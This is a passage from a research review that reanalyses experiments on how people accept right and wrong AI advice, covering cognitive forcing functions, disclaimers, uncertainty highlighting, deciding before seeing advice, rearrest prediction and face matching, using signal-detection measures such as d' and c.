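| Whole decision, forcing | 41% | 26% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Forcing lowered acceptance of right advice by about five points on both scores. On the detection score, acceptance of wrong advice fell much further, and d' roughly doubled. On the whole-decision score, d' did not change, and people only became a little stricter. The detection result lies between the earlier examples of User A, who judged better, and User B, who only became stricter. The whole-decision result looks like a mild version of User B.

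These figures are estimates from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test them. Rounding alone could not produce the pattern, because the gain in d' for detection would still be between about 0.2 and 0.35, and the change for the whole decision would still be within about 0.07 of zero. Sampling error is a bigger concern. The gain of 0.27 for detection has a standard error of roughly 0.15, estimated from the published standard errors and treating the rates as independent. That puts the gain less than two standard errors from zero, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance. A proper test would need each participant's answers.

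Pooling could also distort the figures, since they combine people with different thresholds and three forcing designs that may work differently.

The estimates agree with another research group's reading of the result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) says that forcing reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions as well as its incorrect ones. It suggests that because the interface requires mental effort, people save less effort than before by accepting a suggestion without thinking.

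### Why the totals barely moved

Over 100 questions, the AI's advice would be right on 75 and wrong on 25. For detection, cognitive forcing would gain about five correct answers where the advice is wrong and lose about four where it is right. For the whole decision, it would gain only one or two and lose three or four.

The experiment also measured how many carbohydrates people removed, which gives partial credit for a good but imperfect replacement. When the AI was wrong, people with plain explanations cut the carbohydrates in the ingredient they replaced by 3% on average, and people with forcing cut them by 11%. Over all questions, the reduction was 35.7% with plain explanations and 35.2% with forcing. The same calculation as before implies that when the AI was right, the reduction fell from about 47% with plain explanations to 43% with forcing. So the strict scoring of the whole decision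 does not explain the lack of overall improvement.

Detection and the whole decision probably gave different results because people could check the AI's choice of ingredient against the picture and their knowledge of food, but could not check its choice of replacement. Someone who rejected the AI's broccoli and chose the rice still had to guess which of ten substitutes the formula ranked highest. With forcing, people found the correct ingredient in 27% of the questions with wrong advice, but got the whole decision right in only 9%. People who rejected correct advice could get both choices wrong.

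In the recovered figures, people given plain explanations got about 65 of every 100 whole decisions wrong, and in about 41 of those 65 the AI had given them the right answer. Most of these errors were therefore failures to use good advice, which forcing could not fix because it makes people more reluctant to accept advice.

### Did people just ignore the AI more often?

User C, described earlier, ignored the advice at random and otherwise did not change their behaviour. We can estimate the effect of doing the same here from the group with no AI, if we assume that people who ignored the AI answered as that group did. On the questions where the AI was right, the group with no AI detected the correct ingredient about 40% of the time, calculated as before.

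If forcing made people ignore the AI on a fraction of the questions, that fraction would have to be about 46% to raise their accuracy under wrong advice from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy under right advice would then fall from 72% to 57%, but the recovered figure is 67%.

Ignoring advice at random could also produce the fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48%. If people working alone chose the AI's wrong ingredient one time in ten, as they would by choosing at random, participants would have to ignore the AI on about 30% of questions. Accuracy when the advice was right would then fall to 62%. The recovered figure is closer to 67%, but the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in that figure. So ignoring advice at random probably does not account for all of the detection result, although it may account for some. For the whole decision, ignoring the AI on about one question in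 eight would reproduce both acceptance rates almost exactly.

The figures so far also count questions on which people would have given the AI's answer anyway. Berger and colleagues' method of comparing groups roughly corrects for this by measuring how much the advice reduced disagreement with the AI. Among people who would otherwise have disagreed, acceptance of right advice in detection falls from about 54% with plain explanations to 45% with forcing. Under the same one-in-ten assumption, acceptance of wrong advice falls from 60% to 42%. d' then rises from about −0.2 to 0.1, a gain similar to the one without the correction. The negative starting value means that people with plain explanations adopted the AI's ingredient at least as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, as we would expect if they hardly compared the suggestions with the pictures.

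This correction assumes that questions with right and wrong advice were equally hard. The group with no AI scored 49% on the questions where the AI was wrong and about 40% on the others, so the questions with wrong advice seem to have been somewhat easier. The AI's errors may therefore have been easier to notice than in practice, where an AI may well make mistakes on the same questions that people find hard.

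### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking. They split participants at the median score on four items from the standard Need for Cognition questionnaire. When the advice was wrong, forcing significantly improved whole decisions for the upper half (from 2% to 11%) but not for the lower half (from 3% to 6%). The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

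The difference between the halves is less clear for detection. Both improved significantly when the advice was wrong, the upper half from 8% to 29% and the lower half from 9% to 26%. We can calculate each half's accuracy when the advice was right using the same method as before.

| Detection | H (recovered) | F (published) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Need for Cognition, plain explanations | 85% | 77% | 0.31 |
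| High Need for Cognition, forcing | 81% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Low Need for Cognition, plain explanations | 57% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Low Need for Cognition, forcing | 50% | 37% | 0.33 |

The upper half gained more in d' for detection and gave up less of the good advice. For the whole decision, d' rose slightly in the upper half, from 0.48 to 0.56, and fell slightly in the lower half, from 0.31 to 0.23. This fits the idea that forcing helps people who can use the extra time. But the researchers tested the halves separately, and a significant result in one and not the other does not show that the effects differ. Under wrong advice, the gain in whole decisions was nine points in the upper half and three in the lower, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors, judging from the rounded figures.

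Overreliance alone gives a misleading picture of these groups. With plain explanations, the upper half in Need for Cognition accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time and the lower half 50%, but the lower half was not better at spotting errors. They chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the upper half, and they rejected far more right advice. The upper half also did much better at the task overall, getting 44% of whole decisions right against 23%, so the difference between the groups may reflect knowledge of food or attention to an online task as well as enjoyment of thinking.

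Later work has not settled whether Need for Cognition matters in itself. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each, some without AI and others with one of several kinds of AI advice. People with high and low Need for Cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load, and Cau and Spano suggested that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex. The study did not test forcing designs, so it does not contradict the claim that forcing helps one group more than the other, but it does suggest that the large difference in ability in the meal task may not carry over to other tasks.

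A later study gives a more specific reason to expect on-demand advice to work differently for the two groups. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose which kind of AI help to show a person deciding on exercise prescriptions. When they examined what the system had learned, they found that people low in Need for Cognition rarely asked for on-demand help. With this design, these people therefore work without the AI most of the time.

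### What participants thought of the designs

Participants rated each design from 1 to 5 on four statements. Over the whole sample, the only significant difference in ratings between forcing and plain explanations was that people found the forcing systems more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Trust was a little lower with forcing (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Ratings of difficulty were almost identical.

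The lower ratings came mainly from the people who benefited most. Those high in Need for Cognition trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones (3.56 against 3.89), were less willing to use them (3.44 against 3.75) and found them more complex. The other half's ratings did not differ significantly on any statement.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. People who trusted a design more also accepted more wrong ingredients, but not significantly more right ones. If trust had made people readier to accept everything, both should have risen. This is weak evidence that trusting people were checking less. It cannot show whether the trust or the reduced checking came first, since participants rated the designs after using them.

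The researchers concluded that people might resist forcing in real products. They suggested using it only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to improve the result. Doing this would require predicting when the AI or the person is likely to be wrong.

### Replications and related experiments

There appears to be no direct replication of the experiment or published reanalysis of its data. The sample was too small to compare the three forcing designs. The paper analyses 663 decisions made under wrong advice, which amounts to 221 blocks, or about 44 for each of the five designs with AI. The lack of significant differences among the forcing designs is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

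If the forcing functions do work equally well, the interruption may matter more than the details of their design. In a statistics blog post, *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022) suggests treating a forcing function's effect as an estimate of how much can be explained by people simply paying attention. Researchers who propose a more elaborate explanation or display could then compare their results with this baseline.

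Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether the update design makes people think carefully about the AI's explanations. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. In one experiment, 268 people chose first, then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. The advice improved their decisions, but the explanations did not help them answer later questions about the same nutritional facts. If they had thought carefully about the explanations, we would expect them to have learned something, so this result is a reason to doubt that deciding first makes people study the AI's reasons. The study cannot show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong, because the AI was always right.

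The closest conceptual replication is *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs they saw the AI's answer immediately, and for the other half only if they pressed a key, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

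Each pair either matched or did not, so rejecting wrong advice always gave the right answer, and we can convert the accuracy results into acceptance rates. On-demand advice multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right prediction by 0.87 and the odds of agreeing with a wrong one by about 0.71. Kokje and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = .014), meaning that on-demand advice affected accuracy differently when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But greater reluctance to accept any advice would also produce this interaction. The odds of accepting wrong advice fell further than the odds of accepting right advice, but the difference is only about as large as its standard error. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no change or a modest gain in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

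People who asked for the advice mostly followed it. Compared with people who saw the advice immediately, they did better on pairs where they opened it if the AI was right, and no better if it was wrong. On pairs where they did not open it, they did worse if the AI was right and better if it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for advice when they cannot decide, so opening it is weak evidence of whether they will examine it.

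In Kokje and colleagues' second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. They asked in 20% of cases when the verdict was wrong and 12% when it was right, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But when the verdict was right, they did worse on the pairs where they had asked for the score. They seem to have asked because they were already sceptical, and the score did not lead them to the right answer. A third experiment, in which people decided before seeing the advice, also found no significant difference in overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately. The researchers concluded that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then reject more correct advice too.

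Forcing does not always reduce the acceptance of bad advice either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. Whether a patient will become violent is much harder to check than whether rice has more carbohydrates than broccoli, so extra time to think may not have helped those participants much.

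## Law-test questions and estimates with language model advice

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how often people accepted right advice. A later paper, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), reports how often people accepted both right and wrong advice from a language model. The experiment gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o and tested three ways of making them think harder about it: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the answer. The paper concludes that these steps reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. Its results support this for one of the two tasks but are less clear for the other.

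### Two tasks and three interventions

Each participant answered two multiple-choice questions from the LSAT and made two estimates. They answered every question alone, then saw the advice and answered again.

The LSAT questions were hard. Participants working alone got 36% right, while guessing among the five options would get 20%. One question was why laws requiring helmets at all times do not reduce collisions, even though cyclists who always wear helmets have fewer collisions than those who wear them only on the road. The correct answer was that only very careful riders wear helmets when the law doesn't require it.

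For the estimates, participants looked at photographs of a jar of 403 chickpeas and a jar of 856 jellybeans and judged how many each held. The advice gave a total, calculated by dividing the jar's estimated volume by the volume of one chickpea or jellybean.

The researchers fixed the quality of the advice in advance. On the LSAT questions, GPT-4o argued for either the right option or a wrong one, and the researchers planned for half of the advice to be right. In the estimation task, the advice for each jar had five levels, from much too low to much too high.

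The control group saw a recommendation with an explanation. The other three groups saw altered versions:

- With the disclaimer, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might not know the full context.
- With highlighting, words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink. The cut-offs correspond to probabilities of about 37% and 61%.
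- With the answer withheld, the advice made its case without stating the conclusion. For the LSAT question about helmets, it argued that careful riders avoid collisions through their habits but did not name an option. For the jars, it gave the two volumes and left the division to the participant. Unlike an incomplete explanation, this keeps the reasoning and removes the answer.

### Measuring reliance on a number

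On a multiple-choice question, a person either switches to the AI's answer or does not. With an estimate, she can also move part of the way. Psychologists measure the movement by the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, define as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

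If a person first guesses 300 chickpeas, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400, her weight of advice is 100/200, or 0.5. It is 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the advice. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, and above 1 if she overshoots it.

Studies of advice-taking typically report that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, but this average can describe very different people. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely 30% of the time averages 0.3 without ever compromising. In an earlier study that Love and colleagues describe, the weights clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and the most common strategy was to average their own estimate with the advice.

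To calculate RAIR and RSR, an experimenter must decide how far someone has to move towards the advice to count as having accepted it. Bo and colleagues used three cut-offs. At 0.01, any movement towards the advice counted, and people relied on the advice in 80% of trials. At 0.5, they had to move more than halfway, which they did in 61% of trials. At 0.99, they had to adopt the advice almost exactly, which they did in 33% of trials. A person who always moves exactly halfway counts as accepting all advice, good and bad, at the lowest cut-off and none at the other two.

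Right and wrong advice are also harder to define for estimates. Bo and colleagues compared the advice with each participant's first estimate, so advice of 600 jellybeans could help someone who had guessed 300 and harm someone who had guessed 800. They left out cases in which the first estimate was so close to the advice, generally within 10%, that the participant probably saw no disagreement.

Even so, a participant can do best by partly following advice that is worse than her own guess. Suppose she guesses 300 for the jar of 403 chickpeas and the advice is 544. The advice is further from the truth, but because her guess is too low and the advice too high, moving to 400 makes her almost exactly right. Sorting advice into better and worse than the first estimate does not capture this.

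### The law-test questions

The table gives the published rates for the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues call RAIR "relative LLM reliance", or RLR. They did not calculate d' or c, but both can be calculated from the rates. Their RSR also counts cases in which the first answer and the advice were both wrong. They argue that keeping a wrong answer instead of switching to another wrong one is appropriate self-reliance, because switching would gain nothing and the person may learn from doing the work. With this definition, F is exactly 1 − RSR, even with five options.

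| LSAT questions | RAIR (H) | RSR | ARR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Only the disclaimer raised ARR significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). People who saw it accepted right advice slightly more often and wrong advice 12 points less often. Their d' was much higher than the control group's, and their threshold was almost the same. On these figures, they were more like User A than User B.

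Highlighting had nearly the opposite effect. People accepted wrong advice 18 points less often, but they also accepted right advice 14 points less often, so d' rose by only 0.10 while c rose by 0.41. We would expect this if the highlighting carried little information about whether the advice was right. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would have fit as well, rather than because the claim is doubtful. Bo and colleagues point out that users need to know this to interpret the colours, but they did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words. Participants may have accepted less advice of both kinds because the red words made the page look less reliable.

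When the advice gave an argument but no answer, people were stricter about accepting it and may also have been better at telling good advice from bad. To find out which option the advice supported, they had to compare its argument with the options, which is also a way of checking the argument.

d' is higher than in the control group for all three interventions, which is more favourable than Bo and colleagues' summary that such steps tend to reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. However, none of the gains is secure. Each has a standard error of about 0.3, if we treat every decision as independent, so even the disclaimer's gain of 0.44 is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. All three comparisons also use the same control group. If that group did unusually badly by chance, all three interventions would look better than they are.

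The uncertainty is large because each H depends on few decisions. First answers were right 36.0% of the time, and always choosing correctly between the first answer and the advice would have raised this to 62.1%. So the advice was right and the first answer wrong in about 26% of cases, or roughly 52 decisions in each group.

The published percentages do not quite fit the plan to give correct advice half the time. Bo and colleagues dropped 12.9% of LSAT answers because those answers matched the advice. Even adding all of these to the 26%, the advice was correct at most 39% of the time. This share affects the accuracy figures but not RAIR or RSR.

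Advice raised accuracy from 36.0% to 46.1% across the four groups, and the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to detect the difference we would expect. The disclaimer's effects on RAIR and RSR would together add perhaps three or four percentage points to accuracy, but the standard error for comparing two groups of 200 answers is about five points.

### The estimates

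The estimates support Bo and colleagues' conclusion more clearly. None of the interventions raised ARR significantly at any cut-off.

| Estimates | RAIR (H) | RSR | ARR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any movement (0.01)** | | | | | |
| Control | 91% | 15% | 1.07 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
| Disclaimer | 91% | 22% | 1.17 | 0.57 | −1.06 |
| Highlighted words | 93% | 23% | 1.20 | 0.74 | −1.11 |
| Withheld answer | 67% | 43% | 1.18 | 0.26 | −0.31 |
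| **More than halfway (0.5)** | | | | | |
| Control | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Highlighted words | 80% | 42% | 1.37 | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Withheld answer | 45% | 55% | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| **Almost complete adoption (0.99)** | | | | | |
| Control | 47% | 68% | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Disclaimer | 39% | 79% | 1.91 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Highlighted words | 30% | 77% | 1.34 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
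| Withheld answer | 34% | 67% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Withholding the answer had the largest effect. At the lowest cut-off, it raised RSR from 15% to 43%, so people were almost three times as likely to keep their estimate when the advice would have made it worse. But RAIR fell from 91% to 67%, and d' stayed almost the same (0.30 and 0.26) while c rose from −1.19 to −0.31. Nearly the whole effect was that people took less advice, so reporting RSR alone would overstate the benefit. ARR still rose a little, from 1.07 to 1.18, as it tends to when people become stricter.

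The change in c is more than five times its standard error, assuming that better and worse advice were about equally common. The change in d' is far smaller than its standard error of about 0.3. People almost certainly became more reluctant to accept advice, but their ability to tell good advice from bad could have moderately improved or worsened.

The higher cut-offs suggest a loss in people's ability to tell better advice from worse. When people had to move more than halfway to count as accepting the advice, d' fell from 0.56 to zero, a drop of about two standard errors. They followed 45% of both the better and the worse advice. The published p-value for the fall in RAIR from 80% to 45% is .17, which is probably a misprint, since a much smaller fall at the next cut-off has a p-value of .05.

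The three cut-offs can also act as three bars for accepting advice, like the plausibility ratings suggested earlier for telling whether forcing moves the curves or only the bar. The withheld group's rates do not match the control group's rates at a higher cut-off, as they should if withholding the answer only made people stricter. When the answer was withheld, people followed 33% of the worse advice almost completely, about the same as the control group's 32%, but only 34% of the better advice, against the control group's 47%. The gap is similar between the withheld group's lowest cut-off and the control group's middle one, where acceptance was 57% and 61% for worse advice but 67% and 80% for better advice.

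People in the withheld group were therefore probably not just User Bs. Bo and colleagues suspect that some were satisfied with their own estimates or thought the calculation wasn't worth the effort. These people would be more like User C, who ignores advice without judging it, which lowers d'. Others may have done the division roughly and got a number near the advised one. This would spread out the weights of advice and make the measure noisier, without revealing much about how well people judged the advice. The weights were more spread out in this group than in the others, and some were negative or above 1.

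The difference between the two tasks makes sense if an extra step helps people only when it lets them check the advice. A person who divides 461 by 0.52 learns that the advice is 887 chickpeas, but not whether the jar holds 461 cubic centimetres, which is where the advice is likely to be wrong. To work out the withheld answer on the LSAT questions, people went back to the argument and the options, where the mistake would be.

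The other interventions had smaller effects on the estimates. The disclaimer raised d' by 0.01 to 0.27 over the control group, depending on the cut-off. Highlighting raised d' by 0.44 at the lowest cut-off and reduced it by 0.18 at the highest. It also significantly reduced RAIR at the highest cut-off, from 47% to 30%, although people were as willing as the control group to move their estimates at least a little. Bo and colleagues interpret this as hesitation, in which people use the advice without fully adopting it.

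A study that used only one cut-off could therefore have found that highlighting improved judgement, had little effect or made it worse, depending on which one it used. Researchers need to choose the cut-off before they see the data, or report results for several, as Bo and colleagues did.

Participants did not become more accurate overall with advice. Their average absolute error was 45.7% of the true count before the advice and 47.0% after it, with no significant differences between conditions. Always choosing the closer of the first estimate and the advice would have cut the error to 29.0%.

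### Time and confidence

Bo and colleagues also measured how long people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. The disclaimer, which had the best results on the LSAT questions, took hardly any more time than the plain advice. Highlighting took significantly longer. Withholding the answer, which had the worst results on the estimates, took longest, with nearly double the control group's relative time on that task.

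People's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, it rose more when they made the wrong choice between their own answer and the AI's than when they made the right one (p = .02). But with the disclaimer, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right (p = .04). On the estimates, confidence rose significantly more after right choices than after wrong ones only when the answer was withheld.

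All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also significantly lowered how accurate people thought the advice was and how much confidence it gave them, which fits the idea that highlighting made them wary in general.

### Limits of the experiment

Bo and colleagues chose hard questions that needed no special knowledge, but they used only two for each task. The measured acceptance of wrong LSAT advice therefore depends on how persuasive GPT-4o's wrong arguments were on those two questions. Standard errors calculated over participants do not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and another pair might give a different ranking of the interventions. Two questions per person are also too few to calculate an individual d', so the pooled rates could come from a mixture of As, Bs and Cs.

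The disclaimer result is also statistically fragile. The main results include 36 tests, which cover three measures and three interventions on the LSAT questions and on the estimates at three cut-offs. Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Eight of the 36 are significant. Five of these are rises in RSR and two are falls in RAIR, which we would expect if people just became stricter. The eighth is the disclaimer's effect on ARR. If no intervention affected ARR and its 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The tests are not independent, because the three cut-offs use the same estimates, but even six independent tests would give a 26% chance.

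The tests also appear to be one-sided, counting only differences in one direction as evidence. No p-value in the table is above .5, even where two rates are identical and a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. A two-sided test of the disclaimer would give a p-value of about .08 instead of .04.

Every participant, including those in the control group, committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues did this partly because they worried that paid online workers would otherwise not engage with the questions. The comparisons therefore show only what each intervention adds after people have committed to an answer, not how a disclaimer would affect someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question.

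The bonuses may also have affected the results. People could earn one for a right first answer and another for a right final answer, so someone who was unsure could improve her chances of earning at least one by giving two different answers. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility, which would increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice in every group.

Finally, the advice came from a 2024 model, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The errors they still make may be harder to spot than arguments a model wrote for a wrong option chosen for it. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. People's greater familiarity with chatbots since then may matter less, because participants who used them daily relied on the advice about as much as those who rarely did, though they thought better of it.

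### Do disclaimers work elsewhere?

The disclaimer is the simplest of the three interventions, and many chatbots already display one, so it matters whether its success on the LSAT questions is typical. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a product or making a diagnosis. They find that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cover, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

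An earlier classroom experiment tested almost the same disclaimer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 students on a university database course a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check them. Students answered a question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor was often wrong or unhelpful on this question, and scores fell by 0.14 marks out of 1 without the disclaimer and by 0.05 with it (p = .06). Students who saw the disclaimer also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

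These results can't show whether the students became better judges of the advice or only more reluctant to take it, because either change helps the score when most of the advice is poor. Students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, which is a small sign of better engagement.

The most favourable evidence comes from a different kind of task, judging whether content is true. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), some of the content was genuine and some contained minor or major inventions by a language model. A warning about possible inaccuracies made people better at detecting the inventions and did not significantly reduce their belief in the genuine content, which resembles User A's pattern. But these participants had been asked to judge truth, whereas people using a chatbot usually want to get something done.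 Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

Even an effective prompt doesn't show the user how to check the advice. On the LSAT questions, everything needed to test an argument was on the screen, which may be why a reminder helped there and did little for the jar estimates. An AI's answer can also come with material to check it against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues also consider warnings that describe where a system tends to fail more promising than general ones. In one of the experiments they review, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately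 in three kinds of task.

It is also unclear how long any of these effects last. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, participants in the disclaimer group saw the message only four times, within about ten minutes. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, which occurs in hospitals when staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, or when shown only if errors are especially likely.

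## Deciding before seeing the advice

Every participant in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, so it cannot show how answering first affects people's judgement. That requires showing some people the advice immediately and making others commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues did this with their "update" design, but they pooled its results with those of the other forcing designs. Other researchers have made the same comparison for predicting crime, matching faces and reading X-rays.

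### Predicting rearrest

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years of release. Participants read a short description of each offender, then gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. They judged 14 offenders alone, learning the true outcome each time, and then 25 with help from a statistical model that was right about 66% of the time. In this second part, 260 participants saw the model's estimated probability beside the description. The other 271 gave their own answers first, then saw the estimate and could revise.

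The final yes-or-no predictions were right 57.4% of the time in the group that saw the estimate immediately and 57.6% in the group that predicted first. The rates of false alarms and missed rearrests did not differ significantly either. The researchers set a strict standard for significance (p < .001), but a looser one would not have changed the result for accuracy. Each group made at least 6,500 predictions with the model's help, so if these were independent, a gain of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. The group that predicted first also took longer, averaging 14.9 minutes for all 40 offenders compared with 11.4.

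People's final predictions differed from the model's in 34.6% of cases in both groups. Because every answer is yes or no, this figure and people's accuracy let us estimate H and F. People matched the model in the other 65.4% of cases, and they were accurate when they matched a right prediction or differed from a wrong one. If the model was right 66% of the time for both groups, people in each group agreed with it in about 67% of the cases where it was right and 62% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d' of about 0.15 in both groups, so people could barely tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, and predicting first did not help.

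The probabilities changed more. People who predicted first gave final estimates closer to the model's, differing by 13.3 points on average, against 16.1 in the group that saw the model's estimate at once. If predicting first protected people from anchoring on the advice, their estimates should have been further away. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had recorded an estimate became more aware of the model's influence. Being asked for a second answer may also have encouraged them to change the first.

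This greater use of the model's probabilities hardly affected the yes-or-no predictions. People who predicted first changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but agreement with the model rose by only 3.7 points, from 61.7% to 65.4%, so about a third of the changes must have moved away from the model. This can happen because people saw only the model's probability, and they often predicted a rearrest while giving it a probability below 50%. For example, someone who first says 30% and "no" may see the model's estimate of 45% and switch to 40% and "yes", although the researchers count 45% as a "no".

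### What the reanalysis adds

Guo and colleagues reanalysed these data with their payoff framework and concluded that the groups differed more than they had seemed to. The group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss, which is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. It had a slightly higher discrimination loss, which is the payoff lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Both differences appeared in the yes-or-no predictions and in the probabilities. The researchers inferred that deciding first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without necessarily helping them recognise when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

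The raw scores were almost equal, so this conclusion depends on the standards of comparison, which differed between the groups. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is higher. Here it is the model's own score, because the model was more accurate than the participants. It was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate at once, most likely because the model did better on the offenders this group happened to see. The survey drew each participant's offenders separately, and with samples of this size, chance could easily make the model one point more accurate in one group than in the other. The same raw accuracy is slightly less impressive next to a better model, but a one-point difference in the model's accuracy would change the estimates of d' above by only about 0.02.

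A harder problem is that the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker, depends on what people would have answered alone. Only the group that predicted first recorded those answers for the 25 offenders, so any benchmark or reliance level for the other group has to use an estimate of them. An error in that estimate could produce a difference in reliance loss even if both groups treated the advice identically.

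Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark. A difference in that gap between the groups would move both losses in the same direction, so it can't alone explain why one fell while the other rose. The reanalysis is therefore some evidence that deciding first changes how much people rely on the AI, but it provides no evidence that deciding first helps them tell good advice from bad.

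### Matching faces

In Kokje and colleagues' third face-matching experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of photographs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and 40 in a "conditional" design. In the conditional design, they decided first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and then made a second decision. The researchers had explained this rule, so a participant who saw no verdict could infer that the AI agreed. In the usual commit-first design, people see the advice regardless of their first answer.

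The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. The table shows each outcome as a share of all decisions. The researchers published some of these figures, and the rest can be calculated from them.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only if it contradicted the person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86.9% | 5.8% |
| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 5.4% | 4.7% |
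| Accepted wrong advice (overreliance) | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Saw no advice, both right | – | 82.7% |
| Saw no advice, both wrong | – | 1.9% |
| Final decision correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both designs significantly improved accuracy over working without AI, but did not differ significantly from each other. The conditional design also significantly reduced underreliance and overreliance, but this doesn't show that people judged the advice better, because the overreliance figure leaves out cases where the person made the same mistake as the AI before seeing anything. This happened in 1.9% of decisions (second-to-last row), and the mistake stood because no contradiction appeared. Including these cases, people ended up sharing the AI's mistake in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict at once.

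When the AI was wrong about a pair, people's final decisions matched its verdict 38% of the time in the conditional design and 28% of the time when they saw the verdict at once. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. Kokje and colleagues found that the conditional design led to significantly better decisions when the AI was right and significantly worse ones when it was wrong. They describe people in this design as following advice less, which is true of the verdicts people saw, but people's final decisions agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

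When the AI contradicted their answer, people changed it 44% of the time. They switched in 59% of the cases where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to which switches were good. People who correctly gave up a wrong answer were no more confident than people who made a mistake, although those who rejected wrong advice were more confident.

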